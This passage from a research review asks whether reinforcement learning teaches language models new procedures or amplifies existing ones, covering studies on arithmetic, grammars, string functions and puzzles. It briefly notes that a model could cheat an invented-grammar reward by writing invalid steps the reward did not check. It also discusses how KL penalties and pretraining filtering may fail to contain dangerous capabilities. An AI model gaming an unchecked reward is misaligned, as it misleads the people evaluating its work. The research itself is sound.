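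For a simplified one-layer transformer, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that RL finds this step-by-step method if enough of the training problems are short, meaning that they start near the end of a chain. The method then also works on longer chains than the model practised on. If short problems are too rare, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow, and the model's outputs remain almost unchanged even after a training time exponential in the chain length. The proof assumes that the model starts with a slight ability to take a correct step. Short problems matter because the model can take a few correct steps in a row by chance often enough to earn rewards, and the same step works everywhere along the chain.

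A model can also extend its range without any reward. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-million-parameter model on additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The model then answered 17-digit problems, and the researchers added its answers to the training data without checking them. They trained it further and repeated the process with one more digit each round. After about 84 rounds, the model could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

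Each round added only one digit, and the current model could already handle that increase fairly well. This resembles RL with a reference model that the developer keeps resetting. The procedure failed on multiplication and on finding shortest paths through mazes because the model trained on its own mistakes, which accumulated from round to round. Filtering the answers by length and by majority vote was enough to prevent this.

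### A rare method made common

RL can also produce a large improvement without extending any rule. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* with parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. When the string is long, it is very hard for a neural network to learn to answer in one step, but easy to learn to keep a running answer after each bit. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running answers are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last is the parity.

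In their pretraining data, a proportion p of the examples showed the full running calculation, and the rest gave only the final bit. In the main experiment, each string had 50 bits and p was 0.25. The model learned to work out the answer step by step but never learned to give the correct bit directly. When sampled, it wrote out a correct calculation about a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed, so about 62.5% of its answers were right.

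With greedy decoding, the model showed none of this ability and scored about 50%. A first token that matches the first bit can be the start of a long answer, with probability p, or a short guess that happens to match, with probability (1 − p)/2. Greedy decoding continues the calculation only if p is larger than (1 − p)/2, which requires p to be above 1/3. The researchers found the same threshold in their transformers and proved it for a simpler model.

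RL then raised greedy accuracy from 50% to 100% after relatively few samples, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50. The reason is easiest to see in STaR, an algorithm that trains the model to imitate its correct samples. Long answers are always right and short guesses are right half the time, so keeping only the correct ones doubles the odds of a long answer in every round. One ideal round raises the proportion of long answers from p = 0.25 to 0.4, which is past the threshold. Starting from one in a thousand, passing the threshold takes nine rounds, and starting from one in a million, it takes only nineteen.

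The number of rounds is small, but the long method must appear often enough for the model to learn it in pretraining and sample it during RL. Tsilivis and colleagues' proof of efficient learning requires that long demonstrations do not become exponentially rare as the number of bits, d, increases. Their share may shrink like 1/d² (1 in 2,500 at 50 bits), for example, but not like 1/2ᵈ (about 1 in 10¹⁵ at 50 bits). The condition describes how the amount of training needed grows with d, so it does not set a precise cut-off for strings of any one length.

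In a test on multiplying two 5-digit numbers, where a quarter of the pretraining examples included worked solutions, RL raised greedy accuracy from nearly 0 to about 100%. With 7-digit numbers and worked solutions in only a tenth of the examples, the model did not learn the long method in pretraining under any of three random seeds, and RL did not make up for this.

In all of these tests, the problems had the same length before and after RL, and the successful method was already in the data. The tests are good examples of tail reweighting, Li and Liu's term for making a rare but existing behaviour common. A researcher who looked only at greedy answers would have concluded that RL had created the ability. Pass@k would instead overstate the model's ability before RL, since ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer 99.9% of the time. The answers' length and steps are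 better evidence here.

Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model from Meta, on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included worked solutions. RL quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with worked solutions to every problem. It then kept improving, and its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers think the model drew on the fine-tuning data in the first phase and went beyond it in the second. The later answers may still have come from Llama's pretraining, which the researchers did not control.

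### Longer puzzles and unseen structures

In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines a set of numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. For 4, 3, 2 and 2 with a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) applied GRPO to pretrained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with five and six numbers. They balanced the training puzzles across 114 expression structures because ordinary Countdown data consist mostly of simple additions and subtractions.

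The models had no practice on the longer puzzles but became much better at them. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@32 rose from 2% to 68% with five numbers and from 1% to 41% with six. The 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, reaching 75% and 45%. Reliability dropped much faster than pass@32, as the smaller model's results after RL show:

| Numbers in the puzzle | Average accuracy | At least one of 32 answers correct | All 32 correct |
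|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (in training) | 82% | 93% | 60% |
| 5 | 36% | 68% | 13% |
| 6 | 10% | 41% | 0% |

Whether this counts as creation depends on the sampling budget. A pass@32 of 2% corresponds to about one success in 1,600 attempts if all puzzles are equally hard. At that rate, the original model would need roughly 1,800 samples per puzzle to match the trained model's 68%, and more if some puzzles are harder than others. Park and colleagues note that the models before RL performed much like random guessing, writing one expression after another until they ran out of space, so an occasional success would be weak evidence that the original model had a method for solving the puzzle.

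A second experiment kept the length fixed and changed the structure. The researchers removed every training puzzle built on the form A ÷ B + C, including its four-number extensions. After RL on the remaining puzzles, the model learned to use the missing structures correctly, first the three-number form and later the longer ones. The original model could write all of these expressions, but very rarely for a puzzle that they solved, even with 512 times the training budget. Practice on other structures had therefore improved the model's ability to find the right expression, rather than teaching it a new kind.

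Structure also affected how reliably the models learned. With division as the last operation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when it split four numbers evenly, as in (A + B) ÷ (C + D). Accuracy fell to 77% when the complicated part came first and to 61% when it came last, as in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). In the last case the model has to write "A ÷" before it has worked out the rest, which Park and colleagues call a lookahead bottleneck. The bottleneck did not appear when they trained a model by imitation, so the order of difficulty seems to come from RL and not just from the puzzle.

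This study shows that training on one set of prompts can greatly change behaviour on others, and a KL penalty computed on the training prompts does not directly limit such changes. The penalty used here was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so the study can't show how much of the gains a strict limit would have prevented.

### Rules extended and patterns amplified

These experiments differ in what the model practised and where the researchers tested it:

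| Study | What the model practised | Where the researchers tested it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassoyan and colleagues | RL on sums longer than in pretraining | The same longer sums | A partly working rule extended |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | RL on chains, with enough short problems | Longer chains | A rule extended |
| Lee and colleagues | Its own answers, one digit longer each round | Sums of up to 100 digits | A rule extended step by step |
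| Park and colleagues | RL on puzzles with three or four numbers | Five and six numbers, and unseen structures | A method carried over, but less reliably |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | RL on problems as long as in pretraining | Problems of the same length | A rare method amplified |

RL can thus do more than amplify complete solutions that the base model already produces. In the successful extensions, however, the model could already take the next step at least occasionally, or could learn it on shorter problems. This agrees with the mathematical result that rewarding progress step by step can avoid an exponential search. It also explains why distance from the original training range poorly predicts where extrapolation stops. Lee and colleagues' model went from 16 digits to 100 because each new length was only slightly harder than the last, while Pang and colleagues' model failed at the first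 number past its range.

### From small models to large ones

Researchers can establish causes with small models because they can remove the worked solutions, the short problems or a particular expression structure from the training data, train again and see what changes. Outsiders can't repeat a large released model's pretraining with those examples removed. The small experiments can therefore show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on, but not how often it operates in a large model.

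One reason large models can solve longer problems than those they trained on is that they learn many related tasks together. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association* that small transformers trained only on 16-digit addition could not add longer numbers. When such models also trained on 32-digit subtraction, they often could, although results varied with the random seed. Copying the first number, an unrelated task of the same length, did not help. The researchers also fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on short additions and mazes. Later checkpoints did better on longer problems, even though before fine-tuning the model could not do the addition task and had never seen the maze format.

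This makes a large model's training range hard to define, even for a developer with full access to its data. The model may be able to add longer numbers than any in its addition examples if a related task has longer examples. A base model could also be closer to a new ability than its test results suggest, and RL might then reach that ability sooner than we would expect from a small model trained on a single task.

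Some of the difficulties, such as Dai and Fan's counting limits, do seem to persist in larger models. Park and colleagues also examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes formal mathematical proofs. Proofs with most of the work in the second part made up 35% of its fine-tuning data but only 29% of its output on the same problems after RL. This fits the lookahead bottleneck in Countdown, although the comparison is indirect because the version of the model from just before RL was unavailable.

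Mechanical tasks also make learning unusually easy to direct, because each has a known rule and a perfect check, and most can be extended one step at a time. An open scientific problem may have no obvious easier version, and solving it may require a step unlike any the model has practised. The arithmetic experiments are most informative about behaviour that consists of many familiar steps in a longer or different sequence. Some dangerous behaviour could take this form, such as a long cyberattack made up of ordinary commands. Testing the base model on short tasks might then give little warning of what further RL could produce.

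## Controlled experiments on learning new procedures

Adding longer numbers repeats a step that the model already knows. Testing whether RL can teach a new procedure is harder, because researchers first have to show that the model didn't already know it. Some pretrain small models on data they generate themselves. Others give a released model invented functions or puzzles that its pretraining data are very unlikely to contain.

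### Shorter solutions in an invented grammar

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, of University College London, invented a grammar for this purpose in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. It has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more strings of two to six letters. No two letters share a string, so a string can contract into only one letter. In one version of the grammar, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* to *nd* and *s* to *iq*. A model can reduce the word *ndiq* to a single letter in three steps: *ndiq* → *qiq* → *qs* → *a*.

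The researchers pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions, in which each line applied exactly one rule. In RL, the model received a longer word and had to reduce it to a target letter. It earned a reward of 1 if its lines had the right format and ended in that letter, and 0 otherwise.

An answer could contain at most 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution that applies one rule per line fits within this limit. Each higher level needs one more contraction, so from level 2 onward the ordinary solution is too long. RL used levels 1 to 3, and the researchers also tested levels 4 and 5. Before RL, the model solved these shares of the test problems:

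| Level | Contractions over the limit | Solved within 64 samples | Solved within 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Each level had only 16 test problems, so a single problem accounts for 6.25%. But before RL, the model failed all 16,384 attempts at level 4 and all 16,384 at level 5, so its average success rate on those problems was below about 0.02% at each level, at 95% confidence. After RL, it solved problems at both levels within 16 samples.

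To fit a long solution into the limit, the model had to do more than one contraction per line. A *macro* contraction combines several sequential contractions, such as qiq → a, which turns iq into s and then qs into a. A *parallel* contraction combines independent ones, such as ndiq → qs. The model could also cheat by writing a step that no series of rules allows, such as ndi → s, because the reward did not check the intermediate lines. Since the grammar is fully known, the researchers could classify every step the model wrote.

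Early in RL, successful answers consisted mostly of single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single contractions at around 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. The model discovered new macros at the highest rate at around 10,000 iterations, and by the end most of the macros in its answers had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. The model had therefore built up a stock of reusable steps rather than finding a shortcut by chance each time.

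With a higher token limit, the base model might have solved some of the same problems in the ordinary way, so RL may only have taught it to reduce these words in fewer tokens. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so the experiment can't show whether a strict KL limit would have prevented the macros.

### Why RL kept the valid shortcuts

The researchers compared RL with *rejection fine-tuning*, which, like STaR, trains a model only on its own successful answers. Both methods used the same prompts and number of samples per prompt. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and RL overtook it, with the widest margin on the hardest problems. Rejection fine-tuning explored enough to produce plenty of shortcuts, but a much larger share of them were invalid than with RL.

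Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with failed answers. Suppose that n of the G answers to a prompt succeed, and that a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then pushes the step's frequency in the direction of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

For example, suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures. The result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the success that contains the invalid step. The derivation leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and differences between tokens, so it predicts the direction of the update but not its size. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would change the model in the same direction.

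The success of RL also depended on the pretraining data. When the random chains contained few contractions, RL never reliably produced macros. The researchers then made a control dataset with about as many contractions as a more successful one, but with fewer of them in a row. RL again went poorly on the model pretrained on this data. The base model needed practice with long runs of contractions, though it did not need to see any macros. Testing a base model only on single contractions could therefore miss a difference that determines what it can later learn through RL.

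### The same test in a larger model

A small model trained on arbitrary strings could memorise the shortcuts that earn rewards. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a released model with four billion parameters, on simplifying logic circuits such as A XOR (B XOR B). XOR gives 1 when its inputs differ, so B XOR B is always 0 and the whole circuit equals A. An ordinary solution removes one gate per line, while a macro goes directly to A.

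The researchers replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens. They then fine-tuned the model on what the gates do and how to remove them one at a time, without showing it the macros they planned to study. This fine-tuned model was the base model for this round of RL. It solved 39 of 40 circuits whose ordinary solution fit into 128 tokens, but rarely solved those with longer ordinary solutions, even with 1,024 samples.

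After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing lengths, using only 16 samples. Each solution used at least one valid macro, and a program found no invalid steps. Variable names changed between problems, so the model could not have memorised the strings. In all 42 circuits where they fitted, the model correctly applied the two macros that RL had required.

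It also simplified X OR (Y XOR Y) to X in 7 of 9 circuits, although neither stage of training had required this. But it did not simplify (X AND Y) OR X to X, which uses a rule with a different structure, in any of 11 circuits. The new ability therefore extended only to a rule closely related to what the model had practised. These identities may also have appeared in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data, and arbitrary gate names make them harder but not impossible to recall. The grammar experiment gives better evidence that a procedure was absent from the training data, while the circuit experiment shows that RL can build valid shortcuts in a much larger model.

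### Combining known functions

RL can also teach a model to use two skills together. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names. One function, f, removes adjacent repeated letters, and another, g, puts brackets around each character, so f(aab) is ab and g(f(aab)) is «a»«b». They first trained the already fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using further fine-tuning, to predict each function's output from only its name and the input. They then used RL to reward correct outputs for nested pairs of functions, and tested the model on functions that it knew individually but had not combined during RL.

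Practice on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. The model reached about 90% accuracy on single functions, but less than 25% on pairs and almost zero on triples. RL on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on new pairs, to about 27% on triples, and from 1% to 15% on four nested functions. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples.

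The types of error also changed. Before RL, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to triples and misread it in over a third. After RL on pairs, it no longer ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from working out a single function incorrectly.

The benefit carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number using arithmetic. A model that knew the basic skills for Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on nested string functions raised this to 35% without any RL on Countdown, while RL on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had practised nesting but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

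It is less certain that the ability to combine functions was new. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that a large pretrained model may already have learned patterns of composition, and Llama's pretraining data certainly included code with nested function calls. The fine-tuning on single functions may also have taught the model to ignore nesting, in which case RL partly restored an old skill.

Yuan and colleagues argue against this with results from repeated sampling. On one or two functions, the gap between the models before and after RL shrank as the number of samples grew. On five functions, it widened from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. A widening gap shows that RL did more than choose among answers the base model already gave often. But the gap would also widen if RL had raised a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and would then close only with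 far more samples.

### How better steps make long chains reachable

Because the chances of independent steps multiply, improving each step can make a long chain far more likely to succeed. Ten steps at 50% each succeed together only about 0.1% of the time, while ten steps at 90% succeed about 35% of the time:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
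| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Raising the accuracy of each step by a factor of 1.8 therefore makes success on the ten-step task more than 350 times as likely. A researcher who tested only the whole task might conclude that RL had created an ability from nothing.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this explanation with four invented algebraic systems. In one, each element is three letters, and adding two elements means adding the letters in each position, with A = 0 and wrapping around after Z. For example, ACZ + BBC = BDB. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single-operation problems, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

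Before RL, models failed some of the longer problems in all 128 samples. After RL, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their success rate on the newly solved problems averaged about 60%. The product of the step accuracies also predicted accuracy on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96 for the trained models and for Qwen before training.

The threshold of 128 samples matters. In the researchers' illustration, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the chain 0.24% of the time. It would fail in all 128 samples about 73% of the time but succeed at least once in 1,024 samples about 92% of the time.

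This account doesn't explain the results with nested functions, because more accurate steps are enough only if the model can already put them together. A model with 90% accuracy on single functions should get about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples right, but the model that had practised only single functions scored below 25% on pairs and near zero on triples. It lacked the skill of recognising the nesting and working through it in order. Wang and colleagues may have found better transfer because their expressions looked like ordinary arithmetic, which the models already knew how to work through.

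RL also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while Qwen lost much less. Because training maximises the average reward, large gains on some problems can outweigh losses on others.

Because step probabilities multiply, they also create a problem for containment. Raising one step from 50% to 90% requires a divergence of at least 0.37 nats, and doing the same for ten independent steps requires about 3.7 nats in total. A developer who measured divergence only on single-step problems would see only 0.37 nats, even though the model had become 350 times as likely to complete a ten-step task.

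### Learning an algorithm through partial credit

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that a model never solved in a large number of attempts. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language to describe these factories. One kind of instruction removes the first colour from the tape and uses it to choose the next instruction. Another adds a colour to the end of the tape. In the puzzles they studied most closely, the program had to accept the tapes that contained a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

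Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, failed all 12,800 attempts at 100 test puzzles (128 per puzzle), so its average success rate was below about 0.02%. RL with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no program passing every test.

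They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. Success then rose abruptly, and the final model could solve all the test puzzles. Partial credit had made complete solutions just common enough for the model to find them and for the stricter reward to reinforce them.

Although the language was new to the model, its logic was not entirely so, because the programs resemble finite-state machines, a standard computer science topic that was very probably covered in the model's pretraining data. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that RL can create a practical ability, but weaker evidence that it can create an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

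With partial credit on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model's partial scores rose slightly, but it never produced a complete solution. Practice on other puzzles sometimes worked in place of partial credit. Puzzles about matching repeated patterns prepared the model for the main test, but equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not. A useful intermediate task seems to need a method similar to that of the main test, as well as a suitable level of difficulty.

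### Tasks missing from pretraining

*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that RL depends on pretraining. The researchers trained 45-million-parameter transformers from scratch on two operations on short strings. One replaces every character according to a fixed table, so TSKE3 becomes 4EUOT. The other moves the first character to the end, so TSKE3 becomes SKE3T. They pretrained the models on 67 million examples, briefly fine-tuned each one on familiar tasks, and then applied GRPO.

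If pretraining contained no examples of a new kind of task, RL usually left the model at 0%. Models that had learned to apply the replacement once or twice could not apply it three times, and models that had learned strings of five and six characters failed on strings of seven. RL also failed to teach the same operation in a different alphabet, even to a 500-million-parameter model. Models that had learned both operations could not do one after the other.

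A few examples in pretraining made a large difference. When 2.5% of the pretraining data combined the two operations, accuracy on such problems was about 75%, and RL could add up to 10 percentage points. Examples were needed in every case but one. Models pretrained only on two or three replacements in a row could not do a single replacement, but RL raised their accuracy on it by about 6 points. A single replacement is part of the longer task, so the models had already learned that step.

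Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO sharpens the biases a model acquired in pretraining and cannot discover entirely new solutions. Their proof uses the exponential tilt, which leaves a probability of exactly zero unchanged. But the KL penalty probably did not cause the zeros in their experiments, because even at their largest coefficient, 0.05, the ideal tilt multiplies the odds of success by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

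A lack of successful samples is a more likely cause. GRPO ran for only 60 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, so each run drew at most about 31,000 answers. A solution much rarer than one in 31,000 would probably never have earned a reward. The final tests also used a low sampling temperature, which strongly favours the most probable tokens, so a score of 0% does not show how rare the correct answers were. In the grammar experiment, macros took thousands of iterations to spread. A longer run or partial credit might have changed some of these results.

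Still, in the experiment with nested functions, Llama, which had seen a lot of code in pretraining, learned to combine functions through RL, whereas a small model that had never seen two different operations together did not learn to combine two it knew. The models also differed in size and training, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that part of the ability to combine skills comes from pretraining.

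### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues tested how far a skill carries over once RL has improved it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems generated from templates, then tested it on problems that differed from the training problems in one of three ways. *Exploratory* problems require the practised method on a harder case, while *compositional* problems require two skills that the model practised separately. In *transformative* problems, the practised method fails or becomes unmanageable, so the model has to find another one.

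The exploratory results were mixed. On logic puzzles, RL raised accuracy from 30% to 91% at the practised difficulty, and the model reached 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose 31 percentage points at the practised difficulty but only 8 on harder problems. On the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3%, even when practice included the difficulty level just below.

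RL improved individual skills much more than their combinations. For instance, accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose from 13% to 69%, but gains on problems that combined two skills were typically below 6 points. Closely related pairs gained 7.5 to 15 points in some tests, but these gains shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced one or both skills with less related ones.

Combining skills was much easier in another part of DELTA, where the model wrote programs to simulate a bouncing ball. After practising each complication separately, it solved 60 to 70% of tasks that combined them, such as a box that both moves and rotates, compared with almost none before RL. DELTA suggests that a program can combine skills by merging pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning that joins them.

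Results were worst on the transformative tests. In one, the model practised solving polynomial equations by testing a list of possible fractions. The test then included x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which requires a special substitution. Accuracy on transformative problems often stayed at 0%. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came from easy cases where the old method still worked. On problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, so practising a familiar method may have made the model less likely to use a better one. Performance on the simulation programs also stayed near zero for special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path.

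These are tests of transfer, because RL never rewarded the unfamiliar methods. Practice on the usual problems did not lead the model to a different approach, but RL might still work if the transformative problems were part of training. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about composition, since their model failed on nested functions until RL training included some.

### Practice just beyond the pretrained range

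Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the positive and negative results. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with RL on problems from different ranges. They tested the resulting models with pass@128, counting an answer as correct only if every step was right.

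On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. When the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points, with gains on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations. The base model could solve some of the 11- to 14-operation problems within 128 attempts, but almost none of the longer ones. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which were too hard for the base model, did not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a model's abilities when the training problems are at the edge of the model's competence.

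This fits several of the other experiments. RL on pairs of functions helped most with deeper nesting, where the base model had the most room to improve, and RL in the grammar included problems just over the token limit and led to success on longer ones. Other results show that the edge is hard to locate from the problems alone, because it depends on the model and the reward as well as on the length of the task. For Ni and colleagues' models, a single extra replacement was too remote. The Manufactoria puzzles were too remote when the reward was all-or-nothing, but not when it gave partial credit.

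If researchers instead locate the edge by the base model's success rate, part of the conclusion follows from how GRPO works, since it cannot learn from problems on which every answer fails. The lack of improvement on familiar problems is also partly a ceiling effect, because the base model's pass@128 was already close to 100%. The improvement on problems with 15 to 20 operations is more informative, because RL training did not include them and the base model almost never solved them. But practice on neighbouring problems does not always help, as the greatest-common-divisor test in OMEGA showed.

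Zhang and colleagues also tested how much pretraining a model needs in a new setting, such as problems about schools instead of zoos. RL did not transfer the model's skills to the new setting when that setting made up none or 0.1% of the relevant pretraining data, even though half of the RL problems used it. With 1%, the model could solve problems with up to 20 operations after RL, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. Its correct solutions to simple problems mostly copied structures from the familiar setting, while its correct solutions to harder problems more often had new structures.

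A small amount of exposure can thus be enough for RL to build on. This is encouraging for training useful skills, but it makes dangerous ones harder to contain, because removing most examples of a dangerous subject from the pretraining data might still leave enough.

### Whether a combination counts as creation

One answer is that combining old skills creates nothing new, because the model already knew the functions, single contractions or individual operations, and RL made it more likely to use them in a certain order. On this view, the ten-step example is only elicitation repeated ten times. Ni and colleagues' results support this view, because the model did not learn to combine two known operations through RL when its pretraining had included no combinations.

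The opposite answer is that a model can have the parts of a procedure without having the procedure. Every computer program combines basic instructions and every formal proof combines permitted steps, so if combinations never counted as new, no program or proof would be new. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model could not solve before. They point out that people also learn by combining simpler skills, as the psychologist John Anderson argued in 1982. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly describe RL as building procedures from ingredients that the base model supplies.

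Under Li and Liu's definition, whether training created or elicited a capability depends on what the base model can do within a stated budget, not on whether the capability's parts are new. The solutions at the two hardest levels of the grammar count as creation at 1,024 samples, even though every macro consists of old rules. Some of the longer algebra problems may count as creation at 128 samples and elicitation at 1,024.

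For containment, whether a developer could have predicted the change matters more than what we call it. Testing the base model on whole tasks would not have predicted the change in the grammar experiment, where it failed all of its more than 16,000 attempts at each of the two hardest levels. Testing it on the parts of a task worked better in the algebra experiment, where step accuracy predicted success on longer problems. But that test would have misled a developer about the nested functions, because RL had to teach the model how to combine the parts.

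## Repeated sampling: released models compared with their base models

Researchers compare the coverage of released models with that of their base models to find out how often RL adds new abilities when developers train a model for general use. They draw hundreds or thousands of samples per problem. If RL has made new problems solvable, the trained model should keep its lead however many samples they draw.

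### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues published the best-known comparison of this kind in 2025. For mathematics, they compared purely pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with versions that other researchers had trained with RLVR. For programming and for problems that include pictures, the base models were already fine-tuned, because RL on these tasks tends to be unstable without fine-tuning first. Both models in a pair received the same prompts, with no worked examples added for the base model.

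With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. The base models caught up with more attempts, and in most comparisons they were ahead after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was much the same on the programming and picture problems.

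An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2% of its attempts, and RL raises this to 80% on seven of them but lowers it to almost zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average success rate from 2% to 56%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only seven of the ten. The curves cross at about 60 attempts.

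The trained model solved almost no problems that the base model had not also solved. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one part of a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

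To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems whose answers the model could guess without working, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

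They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token of a text. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity was as low on the trained model's solutions as on its own most typical answers. This suggests that RL was selecting from kinds of solution already typical of the base model, although two problems is a very small sample. Low perplexity also doesn't mean that the base model would produce a particular solution within a few samples, because the token probabilities multiply, and over a long text their product is tiny even if each token is likely.

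In the researchers' own training runs on Qwen2.5-7B, the loss of coverage grew with longer training. In an initial comparison of six RL algorithms, the base model solved 69.1% of held-out competition problems at 256 attempts, and the six trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six did slightly better than the base model. After 450 steps with GRPO, single-attempt success on the competition problems had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, but coverage at 256 attempts had fallen to 63.9%.

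These runs had no KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added a weak one, with a coefficient of 0.001, performance with one attempt stayed about the same, but coverage at 128 attempts was much lower. A penalty for moving away from the base model may therefore not preserve the range of problems that the base model can solve. However, this was a single comparison at one setting, and the cause of the lower coverage is unclear.

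Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. Unlike the RLVR models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike current RLVR, brings in new patterns of reasoning. They attribute the limit on RLVR to the pretrained prior, which makes the first successes possible but also steers the model away from unfamiliar approaches, because most departures from the prior produce nonsense and earn no reward. But the distilled model had more information to learn from, since it saw complete solutions from a stronger model, while RLVR supplied only a mark for each answer.

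### ProRL and its moving reference

ProRL, NVIDIA's long RL run, is the main counterexample. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and used a wider mix of tasks than most earlier runs. Its second version trained for 3,000 steps. The developers argued that base models match RL-trained models mainly in fields such as mathematics, where the base models are already well trained, and that RL can add much more elsewhere. They reported tasks on which the base model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeded.

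ProRL trained with a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent snapshot of the model in training, which helped the model keep exploring during the long run. Each reset allowed the model to move further from its original base model, so ProRL's gains are evidence about what RL can teach when the limit keeps moving, rather than what a model can learn within a fixed distance of its base.

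In the October 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested it with far larger samples. They drew 8,192 answers per mathematics problem and 2,048 per problem in programming, science, logic, language and factual knowledge, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Of 3,404 questions, both the base model and version 2 of ProRL solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. Only ProRL solved another 48, and only the base model solved the remaining 175.

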